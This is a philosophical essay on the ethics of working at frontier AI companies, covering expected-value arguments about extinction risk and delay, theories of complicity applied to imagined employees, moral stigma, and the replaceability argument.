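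Greaves and MacAskill then assumed at least a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and supposed that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent one such catastrophe in a hundred. Together, these assumptions imply a reduction in risk of 1 in 100,000. Even on the lowest estimate of the number of future lives, each $100 would then do as much good as saving 100 lives, whereas $100 spent on malaria nets saves about 0.025 lives. AI safety spending would still do more good if the assumptions overstated its benefit by a factor of a thousand. But the assumptions are guesses, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence shows how much such spending achieves.

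### What a ten-year delay is worth

A smaller example shows how much the case for waiting depends on the number of future people. Suppose that waiting ten years to launch a powerful AI would lower the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 9 percent. Suppose also that launching it immediately would prevent 20 million deaths a year over that decade, about a third of current annual deaths, after allowing for the chance of disaster. Waiting would then result in 200 million more deaths over the decade.

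In expectation, the lower risk saves 1 percent of the 8.2 billion people now alive, or 82 million, and 1 percent of however many people would live later. Every life has equal weight in the table, whether it has begun or not.

| Future people if humanity survives | Expected lives gained by waiting | Gain minus the 200 million lost |
|---|---|---|
| None counted | 82 million | −118 million |
| 10 billion | 182 million | −18 million |
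| 100 billion | 1.08 billion | +882 million |
| 100 trillion | 1 trillion | +1 trillion |

Waiting becomes worthwhile once the future holds about 11.8 billion people, or roughly 90 years of births at the current rate. The future does not have to be astronomically large, and future people do not have to count as much as living ones. Even if each counted for a thousandth as much as a living person, 100 trillion unborn people would still add a billion to the gain from waiting.

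But if other dangers carried a 1 percent chance of extinction every year, humanity could expect to last only about another century, with some 13 billion births, and the case for waiting would barely succeed. Anyone who appeals to a vast future therefore has to believe that people can make the world much safer than that.

### Reasons to preserve humanity without counting possible people

Many people would reject these sums but still think that humanity ought to continue. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die, many of them horribly, even if there is no extinction. The difference seems to be that others will outlive them, and several philosophers have tried to explain why this matters.

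In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas held that people have a basic duty to act in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". This duty does not rest on any right of possible people to be born. Jonas thought a person may gamble with their own life, but nobody may stake humanity's existence to gain something better, because people can live without the highest good. They may stake everything only to escape a supreme evil. On this view, Bostrom's later comparison of superintelligence to surgery fails, because ageing kills every individual but does not threaten humanity, which has always survived by replacing its members. The weakness in Jonas's position is that it rests on a theory of purpose in nature that many readers will not accept.

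In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler began from what people already care about. He imagined that everyone became infertile, so that people now alive lived out their natural lives but had no successors. He conjectured that many activities would then lose their point. A researcher might give up on a cancer treatment that would take decades to develop, and even pleasures without long-term goals might fade. If so, people now alive have a stake in there being later generations that doesn't depend on the interests of the unborn. How strong that stake is depends on a prediction about how people would react.

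Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argued that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. On this view, we should respond to that value by sustaining humanity, which is different from creating as many happy people as possible, just as someone can cherish a language without wanting there to be more languages. This distinction is hard to draw on a total view, which implies that trillions of people living all at once and then dying out is no worse than the same number living equally good lives over a million years.

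Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, objects that we can preserve the Great Sphinx without making another, but humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old. Valuing humanity must therefore commit us to creating at least some people. She also asks what we would be preserving. If a virus destroyed everyone's ability to reason, the species would survive without much of what Frick values in it. But if such abilities are what matter, humanity might continue without any humans, conceivably as a civilisation of AI systems. That would not console the people the AI systems replaced, and an AI that pursued its goals without consciousness or culture would preserve very little.

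Finneron-Burns also assesses extinction as a contractualist, asking which complaints individuals could make against it. She accepts complaints about the pain and early death of existing people and the distress of knowing that humanity is ending, but not about the absence of future people or the loss of civilisation. On her view, extinction would therefore not be wrong if everyone freely chose not to have children and nobody suffered. Extinction caused by AI would usually be very wrong because it would kill people who wanted to live, but the absence of future generations would not make it more wrong.

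### Unknown effects and tiny probabilities

Every appeal to the distant future assumes that people can tell which actions improve it. Greaves and MacAskill imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit later centuries. That person might have tried to spread Christianity by force, without realizing that advancing science could matter far more. Philosophers call this ignorance cluelessness. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people today need not trace every effect of their actions for a thousand years. Extinction is permanent, so preventing it this century is likely to have a lasting effect.

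That reply works better for some acts than for others. Tracking asteroids has little obvious potential to cause extinction, but AI safety research does, because some of it also advances capabilities. Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to assume that success is no more likely than harm. They may be right about the field as a whole, but a researcher choosing between two projects inside a company still needs evidence about those projects, however large the future may be.

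Another objection is that it seems fanatical to always gamble on tiny chances of enormous benefits. Most people would rather save a thousand lives for certain than take a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion, even though the gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation. Greaves and MacAskill think this is one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail, and concede that it is more troubling for individuals than for societies. In their example, a donor who gives $10,000 might lower the risk of extinction by one in 10 billion.

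Employees of a frontier AI company may be in a different position. If a company adds one percentage point to extinction risk and its 5,000 staff contribute equally, each person adds two in a million, before accounting for anyone who would replace them. People wear seat belts on long drives to guard against risks of about that size. Each person's share also amounts to about 16,000 expected deaths among people now alive, so the argument against adding to the risk doesn't depend on there being a vast number of future people.

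### Could AI secure the future?

Concern for future generations can also be a reason to build AI. A well-designed superintelligence might stop engineered pandemics, detect asteroids and keep humanity safe for millions of years. If so, refusing to build it would be dangerous too.

The strength of this argument depends on how large the other risks are. Greaves and MacAskill cite estimates of the chance that a pandemic causes extinction within a century, ranging from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. If the highest estimate applied to every century to come, humanity could expect to last only about 5,000 years. On a total view, a one-time gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction would be well worth taking if it removed that danger for good and nothing else could.

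But waiting would still be better if it made the gamble safer. At 2 percent a century, ten more years without AI's protection would add about 0.2 percentage points of extinction risk. If those years lowered the risk from AI by one point, as in the example above, delay would remove about five times as much risk as it added. The hope of a secure future is therefore a reason to build safe AI eventually, but little reason to hurry unless another danger is much more urgent. A careless rival about to build superintelligence first would be such a danger, which brings back the race argument.

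AI could also make a bad future permanent. Greaves and MacAskill describe an authoritarian leader who uses superintelligence to defeat all opposition and then hands power to an AI with the same goals. Such a regime might be very secure, and it would be so bad because of its permanence.

### Avoiding harm or reducing risk

An individual's duty to future generations could be only to avoid adding to the danger. Jonas's command fits this reading well, since it forbids risking humanity for the sake of improvement. Most people already meet this duty because they have nothing to do with building AI, but it gives an engineer who trains ever more powerful models a strong reason to stop.

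The duty could also be read as requiring people to reduce the danger. On a total view, an extra percentage point of risk is equally bad whether someone causes it or fails to prevent it. An engineer who quits for an unrelated job stops adding to the risk but does nothing to reduce what remains. If the same engineer could lower that risk by doing safety work inside the company, this reading would favour staying, and it could favour an outsider joining. Greaves and MacAskill's own list of organisations working on AI safety included teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

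Greaves and MacAskill use a principle about stakes to get from what would be best to what a person must do. They argue that when the stakes are very high, people ought to choose one of the best available options, as long as the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor and no serious moral constraint rules it out. Heikkinen objects that this conflicts with views that limit how far many small claims can add up to outweigh one large claim. *Staking Our Future* discusses how the non-identity problem also challenges the step from better outcomes to duties. *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* responds that a reason can be decisive for a good person even if ignoring it would not breach a duty. On that view, reducing the risk might be the right choice for someone even if others can't demand it.

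The condition about moral constraints matters most to people considering a job at an AI company. If it is wrong to help a company impose this risk, an applicant can't justify joining by the size of the future alone. They would have to show that their role does not make them complicit, or that the good they would do is great enough to override the constraint.

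## When does helping make a person complicit?

Suppose a frontier AI company does wrong by continuing to pursue superintelligence on its own authority. A few executives and directors make that decision, but they need thousands of other people to carry it out. Whether those people share the responsibility depends on what complicity is, and philosophers disagree about that.

The disagreement is easier to see with five imaginary employees of one company. A researcher trains larger models, and an alignment researcher tries to make them do what people intend. A security engineer stops thieves from copying the models, a salesperson sells access to them, and a cook makes the staff lunch. All five have heard their chief executive say that AI might kill everyone.

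### Helping by making a difference

Gardner (2007) argued in *Complicity and Causality* that a person is complicit in a wrong only if they contribute causally to it. Principals and accomplices both change the world, but accomplices do it through what the principals do. For example, someone who hires a hitman causes a death without being the killer.

On this theory, a person is complicit only if their help contributes to the wrongdoing. If a woman lends a burglar a ladder and he leaves it in the van, she has tried to help and failed, which may be wrong but isn't complicity. If he uses the ladder to get in, she is an accomplice, even if he could have got in some other way.

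Gardner also thought preventing wrongdoing is everyone's concern, so merely failing to stop a wrong can make a person an accomplice. On its own, this view would implicate almost anyone who could protest against AI companies but doesn't. But people are usually much better placed to avoid their own wrongs than to stop other people's, and Gardner thought this keeps the number of accomplices fairly small.

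The researcher clearly takes part in the company's gamble, because the company takes it by building larger models. The salesperson brings in money for the next model. The cook hardly contributes at all, though the lunches may keep engineers at their desks a little longer. The alignment researcher is a harder case. Techniques that make a model obedient also make it easier to sell, and reassuring test results may give executives the confidence to go ahead. If the work has either effect, the alignment researcher has helped the company take the gamble, even while making it less dangerous.

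### Helping by joining in

In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity* (2000), the Berkeley philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which about 8,000 airmen took part. He holds each of them accountable for the whole firestorm because each intended to do his part in it. The city would still have burned if any one airman had stayed behind, so none of them would be complicit if complicity required making a difference to the outcome. Each man's intention meets what Kutz calls the "threshold condition" of accountability, but how much blame he deserves is a further question.

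Defenders of the causal theory can fairly reply to this example that each crew's bombs set fire to something, so an airman helped to burn Dresden even if it would have burned without him.

A lookout whom nobody needs is a better test. In New Zealand, a man named Larkin overheard men planning to rob a liquor store and, without telling them, went to keep watch outside. The break-in was over before he got there, so the court convicted him only as an accessory after the fact. But suppose he had arrived in time and no police had come. Most people would call him an accomplice even though he would not have affected the burglary, a judgment that Kutz can explain but Gardner cannot easily explain.

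A security engineer at an AGI company takes part in the project much as a lookout takes part in a robbery. Even if no thief ever gets near the models, the engineer guards them so that the company can keep training them. Keeping dangerous models away from people with worse plans might justify the job, but the engineer would still be participating.

The cook is not complicit on Kutz's theory, because the cook intends to make lunch, not to build superintelligence. That seems right, but the theory also implies, more oddly, that a second cook who makes the same soup would be complicit if they believed in the company's mission and thought of lunch as a contribution to it. The alignment researcher could also escape responsibility by thinking of the job as restraining the company rather than helping it. *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing* (Lawson, 2011) extends the principle to people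 who participate knowingly, whatever they intend. The alignment researcher could not escape responsibility this way under the broader principle, but the first cook also knows what the company does. Anyone who adopts it needs to explain how participating in a project differs from working near it.

### Complicity by degrees

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin think the useful question is how complicit someone is. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their book, they define complicity as a secondary contribution, "of a causal (or potentially causal) sort", to someone else's wrong. The word "potentially" means that a lookout counts as complicit even if nobody needed one. They exclude people whose involvement could not have affected the wrong, such as someone who pardons it long afterwards. They also exclude co-principals,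 who commit the wrong together and bear full responsibility for it.

To be blameworthy, helpers must act voluntarily. They must also know, or be at fault for not knowing, that they are contributing and that what they contribute to is wrong. They need not share the wrongdoer's aims. How much blame they deserve depends on four factors:

- **Badness:** how bad the principal wrong is.
- **Responsibility:** how freely the helper acted, and how much the helper knew or should have known.
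- **Contribution:** how essential the help was, how close it came to the wrong, when it came, whether the helper could reverse it, and what part the helper had in planning.
- **Shared purpose:** how far the helper's aims overlap with the wrongdoer's, and how strongly those aims guide what the helper does.

Joseph Reagle's summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the formula that combines them:

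blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but isn't responsible for doing so, so the blame is zero. A helper who dislikes the wrongdoing can still deserve blame under the first half of the formula.

Some invented scores show how it works. All five employees contribute to the same wrong, so its badness is 1 for each of them, and everything else is scored between 0 and 1. The researcher, with full responsibility, a contribution of 0.6 and a shared purpose of 0.8, gets a total of 1.4. An alignment researcher with full responsibility, a contribution of 0.2 and a shared purpose of 0.1 gets 0.3. A cook with half responsibility, a contribution of 0.001 and no shared purpose gets 0.0005.

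The formula is much less useful for comparing different wrongs. If badness were measured in expected deaths, a murder would score 1 and a 10 percent chance of extinction would score 820 million. The cook would then get about 4 for contributing one part in 100 million, while a willing getaway driver who contributed 0.5 to a single murder would get 1.5. This implies that the cook is worse than the driver, which nobody should believe.

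A researcher who adopts a company's plan and trains a dangerous model may be committing part of the wrong, rather than helping someone else commit it. In a similar case, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* classes consultants who install a biometric database for an oppressive regime as co-principals, not accomplices, if the regime uses it to track innocent people.

Blame for complicity is only *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against a person but other considerations may outweigh it. Lepora and Goodin think Oskar Schindler was complicit with the Nazis and was right to be, because his dealings with them saved many Jewish people from being murdered. An alignment researcher could likewise admit to being complicit and still defend the job. But the researcher would have to argue that the job does enough good, since good intentions do not cancel the contribution.

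### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic theologians have a much older way of classifying helpers. Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century Italian bishop, distinguished *formal* cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's bad intention, from *material* cooperation, in which the helper contributes without sharing it. On this view, formal cooperation is always wrong, but material cooperation may be acceptable if the helper's act is not wrong in itself and the helper has a good enough reason. The reason must be stronger when the wrong is more serious or when the help is closer to it (*proximate* rather than *remote*).

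Keeping one's job is not always a good enough reason to help someone do wrong. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the view that a servant commits no mortal sin by knowingly helping his master climb through a window to rape a young woman, if he does it because he fears dismissal.

Nobody at the AI company intends the catastrophe, but a researcher who wants the company to build superintelligence despite the danger cooperates formally, by sharing the intention that makes the project wrong. A researcher who only wants the salary still does the dangerous work, and most theologians consider such direct help as wrong as formal cooperation.

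| Employee | Causal contribution (Gardner) | Intentional participation (Kutz) | Degree of blame (Lepora and Goodin) | Catholic teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Complicit | Complicit | High; perhaps a co-principal | Formal, or too direct to justify |
| Alignment researcher | Complicit if the work helps the company go ahead | Depends on whether they mean to advance the project or restrain it | Low to moderate | Proximate and material; needs a very serious reason |
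| Security engineer | Complicit if the company relies on the protection | Complicit | Moderate | Proximate and material; needs a very serious reason |
| Salesperson | Complicit through revenue | Complicit if they mean to help the company grow | Moderate | More remote; a living may not be reason enough |
| Cook | Barely, if at all | Not complicit | Almost none | Remote; a living is reason enough |

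It is least clear whether alignment researchers are complicit, and they cannot settle the question by introspection. It would help more to find out whether executives have ever delayed a model because of the team's findings, or have only used them to release models sooner.

### Can someone be complicit in a disaster that never happens?

If the company's gamble comes off, nobody dies. It may then seem that the employees have helped to do nothing wrong.

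Thomas Nagel discussed this kind of problem as *moral luck*. Two people drive home drunk, and one of them hits a child who runs into the road. We blame that driver far more, although the other was just as reckless. But we think the lucky driver also did wrong, and a friend who handed over the car keys is complicit in the reckless drive whether or not it ends in an accident. Similarly, if the principal wrong in AI development is exposing people to a risk, it is complete once they have been exposed, and a researcher who helped to expose them is complicit at that point under all the theories above.

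Lawyers disagree about whether someone who tries to help with a crime but fails should be held guilty. In a famous Alabama case from the 1890s, a judge named Tally sent a telegram to stop an operator from delivering a warning to a man whom Tally's brothers-in-law were hunting, and they killed the man. Suppose Tally's telegram had never got through and the man had left town. Under the traditional common law, Tally would not have been guilty as an accomplice. Under the US Model Penal Code, he would have been guilty of attempted murder, because he had done everything he could to help.

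In *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan separate the scope of someone's blame (what they are to blame for) from its degree. Luck considerably affects the scope, but people mostly control the degree. If two AI companies were equally reckless and one lost control of a model that killed a million people, only that company's researchers would be to blame for the deaths. Yet they need not be worse people than the researchers at the other company, or have chosen more recklessly.

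When an AGI project risks extinction, it is especially unwise to wait for the outcome before blaming the people who helped, because nobody would be left to blame them if the project caused extinction. If it succeeded, people might be too grateful to blame them for taking the risk.

A better objection concerns timing. A company that trains models today may be exposing people to little risk of extinction now, and it could still stop before it builds something uncontrollable. An employee would be contributing to a wrong that the company has not yet committed. Aid organisations face a similar uncertainty. A charity that sends food to a refugee camp isn't to blame if a warlord unexpectedly steals it, but it takes on some responsibility if it sends more after learning that he will probably steal that too. An engineer who joined an AI company ten years ago could more easily plead ignorance than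 one who joins now. Someone who expects to leave before the danger becomes serious may also be unable to take back much of their work, because a company keeps the methods its researchers develop.

### Lawful companies and well-meaning staff

Moral complicity, unlike being an accomplice in law, doesn't require a crime, so people who help AI companies train larger models could be complicit even though the training is legal. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies Lepora and Goodin's theory to fertility clinics that lawfully sell patients expensive extras with little evidence behind them. A doctor who follows clinic policy by offering the extras is complicit, because the clinic couldn't sell most of them without doctors. A colleague who never offers them but says nothing is guilty only of acquiescence.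 Stanbury and colleagues think that both owe a moral response, which could be to challenge the policy, reduce their own part in it, or at least state their concerns openly. By that standard, even a cook at an AI company might owe some response if an occasion to speak arose.

Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that developers of civilian AI are responsible for military uses they could reasonably foresee, even if they did not intend them. They imagine a machine that kills a stranger whenever you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If you have never heard of the machine, you are not to blame for breathing. But if you throw a rock at someone's head, you cannot escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land. They say developers can reduce their responsibility by taking steps to prevent such uses, and they suggest wider testing,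 hidden markers that identify a model, and monitoring for misuse. The same reasoning applies to a loss of control over AI, a risk that AI companies' own leaders have publicly acknowledged.

An engineer who sincerely believes the risk is negligible may be blameless. The case is harder for one Anthropic employee who works on capabilities, believes this reduces existential risk on balance, and still sees about a 25 percent chance that it is a horrible and immensely harmful mistake. That person can't claim ignorance of the danger, but plainly has a different purpose from someone indifferent to it. The moral question is then mostly whether the belief is reasonable, and a large salary is a reason to check it with people who don't receive one.

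### Responsibility spread over thousands

Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody perceptibly by itself. He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together they cause agony, but each torturer can truthfully say that no victim felt any difference. Parfit used the case to show why people are mistaken to feel less responsible for a wrong when many others contribute to it.

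AI staff can't use even the torturers' excuse, because a small addition to the risk of extinction is not a small harm. The earlier figure of 16,000 expected deaths per employee unrealistically assumed that all employees had equal shares. If the cook's share were a ten-thousandth of that figure, the cook would still account for between one and two expected deaths, and a lead researcher's share could be many times the average.

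Employees may also bear some blame for what their colleagues do. Collins and de Haan think this depends on how far members of a group share intentions, influence one another and have common knowledge of what they are doing. A research team that plans a training run together meets all three conditions, but the cook and the team meet almost none of them, even though they work in the same building. A large company can therefore contain a small group whose members each bear a lot of blame and many other people who bear very little.

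### Should people who work on AGI face moral stigma?

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks critics of AI companies are far too polite. He argues that people judge other people, not just policies or market forces, so if critics say an industry is endangering everyone's children but won't condemn anyone in it, the public will conclude that they don't mean it. He wants critics to denounce those who lead, fund, staff and defend AGI projects as "traitors to our species", then offer a way back to anyone who leaves and blows the whistle. His condemnation extends to safety staff, whose work he regards as largely safety-washing, which makes a company look more responsible than it is.

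Part of the case is practical, since critics can't take away an engineer's salary but can make the job less prestigious. Miller also thinks the gentler approach has been tried long enough, because safety advocates spent a decade talking to AI developers and taking jobs with them while the danger grew.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, agrees that people who build AGI should face stigma, regulation and financial pressure. But he insists that being responsible for building it is very different from being associated with it. He would exempt people who develop self-driving cars, for example, and people who work on AI in order to stop it. Miller largely accepted this distinction and does not object to narrow AI.

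The harder cases are inside the frontier companies, where everyone has the same employer. Stigma is a punishment, so it should be proportionate to each person's fault. A researcher who trains larger models while believing that they may kill everyone is a reasonable target for severe criticism, and the executives are even more so, but a cook is not. An alignment researcher might deserve criticism or thanks, depending on the effects of the work, which outsiders can seldom see. Strangers who know only where these people work will treat them all alike.

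Miller compares AI with tobacco, which kills about 8 million people a year. Superintelligence could kill 8 billion, so even a 10 percent risk of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, about as many as tobacco causes in a century. The comparison shows how serious the wrong may be, but a person's character also depends on what they believe they are doing. Tobacco executives knew that their product killed people, while many AI developers sincerely expect theirs to save lives.

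It is uncertain whether stigma would work. An alignment researcher at OpenAI who had been open to talking with critics said that comparisons with Nazis made those conversations less appealing. One reaction proves little, but stigma seems likely to drive away conscientious employees before it affects indifferent ones. Critics can avoid some of this by condemning the work rather than the person. Engineers have little reason to keep listening to critics who call them evil, but they can change projects if they are told that training a larger model is wrong.

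### Is the worry really about clean hands?

The Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn said that a courageous person may let lies come into the world, "but not through me". A critic might find this self-absorbed, because an engineer's refusal to take part in a dangerous project doesn't help the people at risk unless it reduces the danger. Bernard Williams called this fault moral self-indulgence, in which someone's concern shifts from other people to their own image as a good person.

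Some writers on humanitarian aid call it moral narcissism to avoid complicity at the expense of people who need help. Médecins Sans Frontières was treating up to 35,000 people for HIV in Myanmar when the government told it to leave Rakhine state, where the army and others were persecuting the Rohingya minority. The organisation decided to stay in the country even if it had to suspend its work in Rakhine. Some people argued that its silence about the violence made it complicit, but many patients could have lost their treatment if it had left in protest.

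Walker and London (2018), in *Weight(s) of complicity*, reply that ignoring complicity can encourage a narcissism of its own. This might happen at an AI company if someone sure of their own good intentions stopped checking what the company does with their work. Walker and London argue that an organisation that helps wrongdoers risks harming other people, compromising its own integrity and losing the public's trust. Only the second of these risks concerns its own moral purity. They doubt that there is one best way to weigh the three, and suggest that aid may work better if different organisations weigh them differently. People who fear AI might also do better if some joined AI companies and others refused.

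Gardner's account suggests the best reply to the charge of self-absorption. Only I can keep my promises, but that doesn't mean only I should care whether I keep them. Similarly, only researchers can stop their own contributions, but the reason to stop is the danger to everyone else. It makes sense for them to pay special attention to their own part because that is what they can most easily change. The charge is more convincing against someone who gives up work that was making other people safer and gains only a clear conscience.

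## Does it matter if someone else would do the work anyway?

An engineer who turns down a job training larger models may make nobody safer, because the company can hire the next candidate. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if you did not. The EA Forum illustrates it with an example from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations seems to have saved 100 people, but another surgeon would probably have performed many of those operations. By the same reasoning, an AI engineer may do less harm than it seems.

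Frontier AI companies similarly argue that less careful rivals would build superintelligence without them. This argument needs to be considered separately because a company with thousands of staff may be hard to replace even if each of its engineers is easy to replace.

### George the chemist

Bernard Williams described the classic case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he can't find work, and the strain on the family is harming his small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George objects to such research. The chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no scruples and will probably advance the research faster.

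A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer. He traced it to the doctrine of negative responsibility, on which people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Under that doctrine, what George must do depends on other people's projects. If opposing such weapons is one of the commitments around which George has built his life, he can't treat it as one satisfaction among many and drop it whenever a stranger's plans change the utilitarian calculation. Williams called the demand that he do so an attack on his integrity.

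Even Williams did not think integrity should always prevail. In his other case, soldiers in a South American town are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free the rest if a visitor named Jim will shoot one. Williams supposed the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, though he thought nobody could discover this just by asking the utilitarian's questions. Jim can be practically certain that all twenty will die if he refuses. Williams added in a later essay that the more horrible an act is, the more probable its good results must be to justify it. An engineer considering a job at an AI company faces far higher stakes than Jim, but nobody can promise that taking the job would save anyone.

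The later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* (1981), answers the charge that refusals like George's are morally self-indulgent. Williams argues that whether they are depends on motive. A man may behave recklessly out of love for Isolde, or because he likes to think of himself as a great Tristan, and only the second man is self-indulgent. A utilitarian can have the same fault if he cares more about being a benefactor than about the people he benefits. Solzhenitsyn's words "not through me" don't reveal a person's motive, because anyone who says them must have some further reason for refusing. Refusing despite serious personal consequences is some evidence that the reason isn't vanity.

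But a sincere refusal can still be mistaken. Williams himself asked how far a strong objection to killing people is an objection to their deaths. Many engineers who refuse AI work do so because it could kill people. If good evidence showed that taking the job would make those deaths less likely, the same concern would give them a reason to accept it. The appeal to integrity is stronger for someone who objects to the work itself, as a pacifist objects to making weapons even if nobody ever fires them.

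### Small effects and no effects

The Oxford philosopher Jonathan Glover challenged Williams in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). Glover noticed that "if I don't, someone else will" would excuse almost anything, because somebody is always willing to be a hired killer or run a gas chamber. But he thought that consequences decide what people should do, so he couldn't dismiss the excuse outright and instead looked for consequences that it leaves out.

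Some people who claim to make no difference actually make a small one. In Glover's example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers have lost their lunch again. Glover concluded that when harm comes in degrees, each contributor causes a fraction of it. An election is different, because one more vote for a candidate already winning by a thousand does not change who wins.

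If an equally able replacement would do the same work, the engineer's effect on the project may be zero. Glover responded by looking at side effects. A chemist who turns down weapons research can do something useful instead. Refusing on moral grounds also makes the research slightly less respectable among colleagues, which a rejected applicant's complaints about the job market would not do. Someone who takes the job to slow the research down must keep pretending to be enthusiastic, and the dishonesty may spread to the rest of their life.

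Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover called these spirals. For example, when people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. Resignations from an AI company might work the same way if each one made it easier for the next person to leave, but nobody can reliably predict when a spiral will start or how far it will go. Glover admitted that side effects don't always favour refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects would influence hardly anyone by refusing, and would give up a great deal.

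Drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, Glover explained why it doesn't help to ask what would happen if everyone took such jobs. A full description of the choice has to include that an equally qualified person would otherwise accept. If everyone in exactly that position took the job, the laboratory would do no more research than if they had all refused and been replaced. Glover also thought that people confuse judging an act with judging a person. We may admire the honesty and courage of someone who refuses and still think refusing was a mistake.

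### Which jobs could replaceability excuse?

The philosopher William MacAskill, another co-founder of 80,000 Hours, used replaceability to argue that a controversial job could be the best choice. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014) argues that every moral theory should give some weight to making a difference, and that this is often what matters most in career choice. A banker might do more good than a charity worker by giving away much of a salary that the next candidate would have kept. An altruist in a harmful job might also do less harm than someone else would.

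*If you want to do the most good*, an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post, objects that this argument has no moral limit. It could justify dealing drugs or dropping a nuclear bomb if someone equally qualified were willing to do it. MacAskill tried to set a limit by distinguishing controversial careers, such as banking, from reprehensible ones, such as contract killing. He thought that morally sensitive people probably couldn't bring themselves to do reprehensible work, and that doing it would ruin their influence on others. The post replies that people who do terrible things often think well of themselves, and that a good reputation is a poor guide to morality, as with the drug lord Pablo Escobar, who built houses and schools.

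In the comments, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested a firmer limit, under which replaceability can't excuse gross violations of people's rights but may excuse a job that contributes only indirectly to harm. The post's author replied with the example of ten killers whose work still seems reprehensible even though each gives their victim a dose of poison too small to be fatal on its own.

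Capabilities work could fall on either side of Chappell's line. If a company violates people's rights by exposing them to a risk of extinction, the engineers who build the model resemble the ten poisoners. Someone who thinks the company violates no rights until it launches something dangerous could compare the engineers to bankers for now.

80,000 Hours came to regret stressing replaceability. *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think* (2015) acknowledges that the organisation had used the idea as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs, and that readers had given it too much weight. The organisation's later guide to frontier AI companies points out that high salaries and fast hiring suggest a shortage of talent. If so, another capable engineer adds to the total work done instead of just taking someone else's place.

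### How much work does a refusal prevent?

A simple economic model shows how much. When one more person becomes willing to work in an industry, pay falls very slightly. Employers then hire a little more, and a few other people decide to work elsewhere. Let *d* be the percentage by which employers increase hiring when pay falls by 1 percent, and *s* the percentage by which the number of willing workers shrinks. Economists call these the elasticities of demand and supply. The extra worker raises total employment by

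*d*/(*d* + *s*).

If *d* is 1 and *s* is 0.5, the increase is 1/1.5, or about 0.67 of a job. In an industry of 1,000 people, pay falls by about 0.067 percent. On average, employers create two-thirds of a job and a third of a worker leaves. A refusal has the opposite effect, preventing about two-thirds of a job's worth of work while other people fill the remaining third.

Those elasticities are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If companies have a fixed number of posts and will fill them at any salary, *d* is zero and a refusal prevents nothing. A refusal also prevents almost nothing if vast numbers of equally good people would join for slightly higher pay, because *s* is then very large. If nobody else would join at any salary, *s* is zero and a refusal eliminates the whole job.

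People also differ in skill. If replacements are 80 percent as productive as the person who refuses, the refusal prevents 1 − (0.33 × 0.8), or about 0.73, of that person's work. If the person who refuses is a researcher twice as productive as the replacements, the refusal prevents 2 − 0.33, or about 1.67, times the work of one replacement.

The older chemist's advice to George also depends on this. In a laboratory with one vacancy, a reluctant George keeps out a zealous rival and slows the research. In the industry described above, he keeps out only a third of a rival on average. He would then slow the work only if he did less than a third as much as the rival would, which an employer would probably notice.

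Counting jobs still misses part of the effect of refusing. The thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) explains that a replacement leaves another job, which someone else then fills, and so on down a chain. An engineer who replaces a refuser at Anthropic may have come from OpenAI, in which case some of the harm has only moved. The replacement may also be an AI. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is already doing enough research to speed up progress, so companies may increasingly get work done without filling a vacancy.

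80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. Still, the excuse that someone else would do the work is weaker if vacancies stay open for months or projects stall after resignations. It is stronger if many equally good applicants compete for a fixed number of posts. But in that case a safety researcher could also claim less credit, since another applicant might have done the work just as well.

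### A share of the harm and the difference one person makes

Suppose that a company with 10,000 staff creates a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, which amounts to 820 million expected deaths, or 82,000 per employee if divided equally. The number of expected deaths an employee would prevent by leaving depends on how much their departure would lower the risk, not on their share of the total.

Parfit used a rescue to show why it is a mistake to judge an act by one's share of the total benefit. Four people can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform that raises a lift. If I am one of the four, my share is 25 lives. But a fifth person is ready to take my place, and I could save ten other people by myself somewhere else. If I go by shares, I stay with the miners because 25 is more than ten, and the ten people die even though the miners would have been saved without me.

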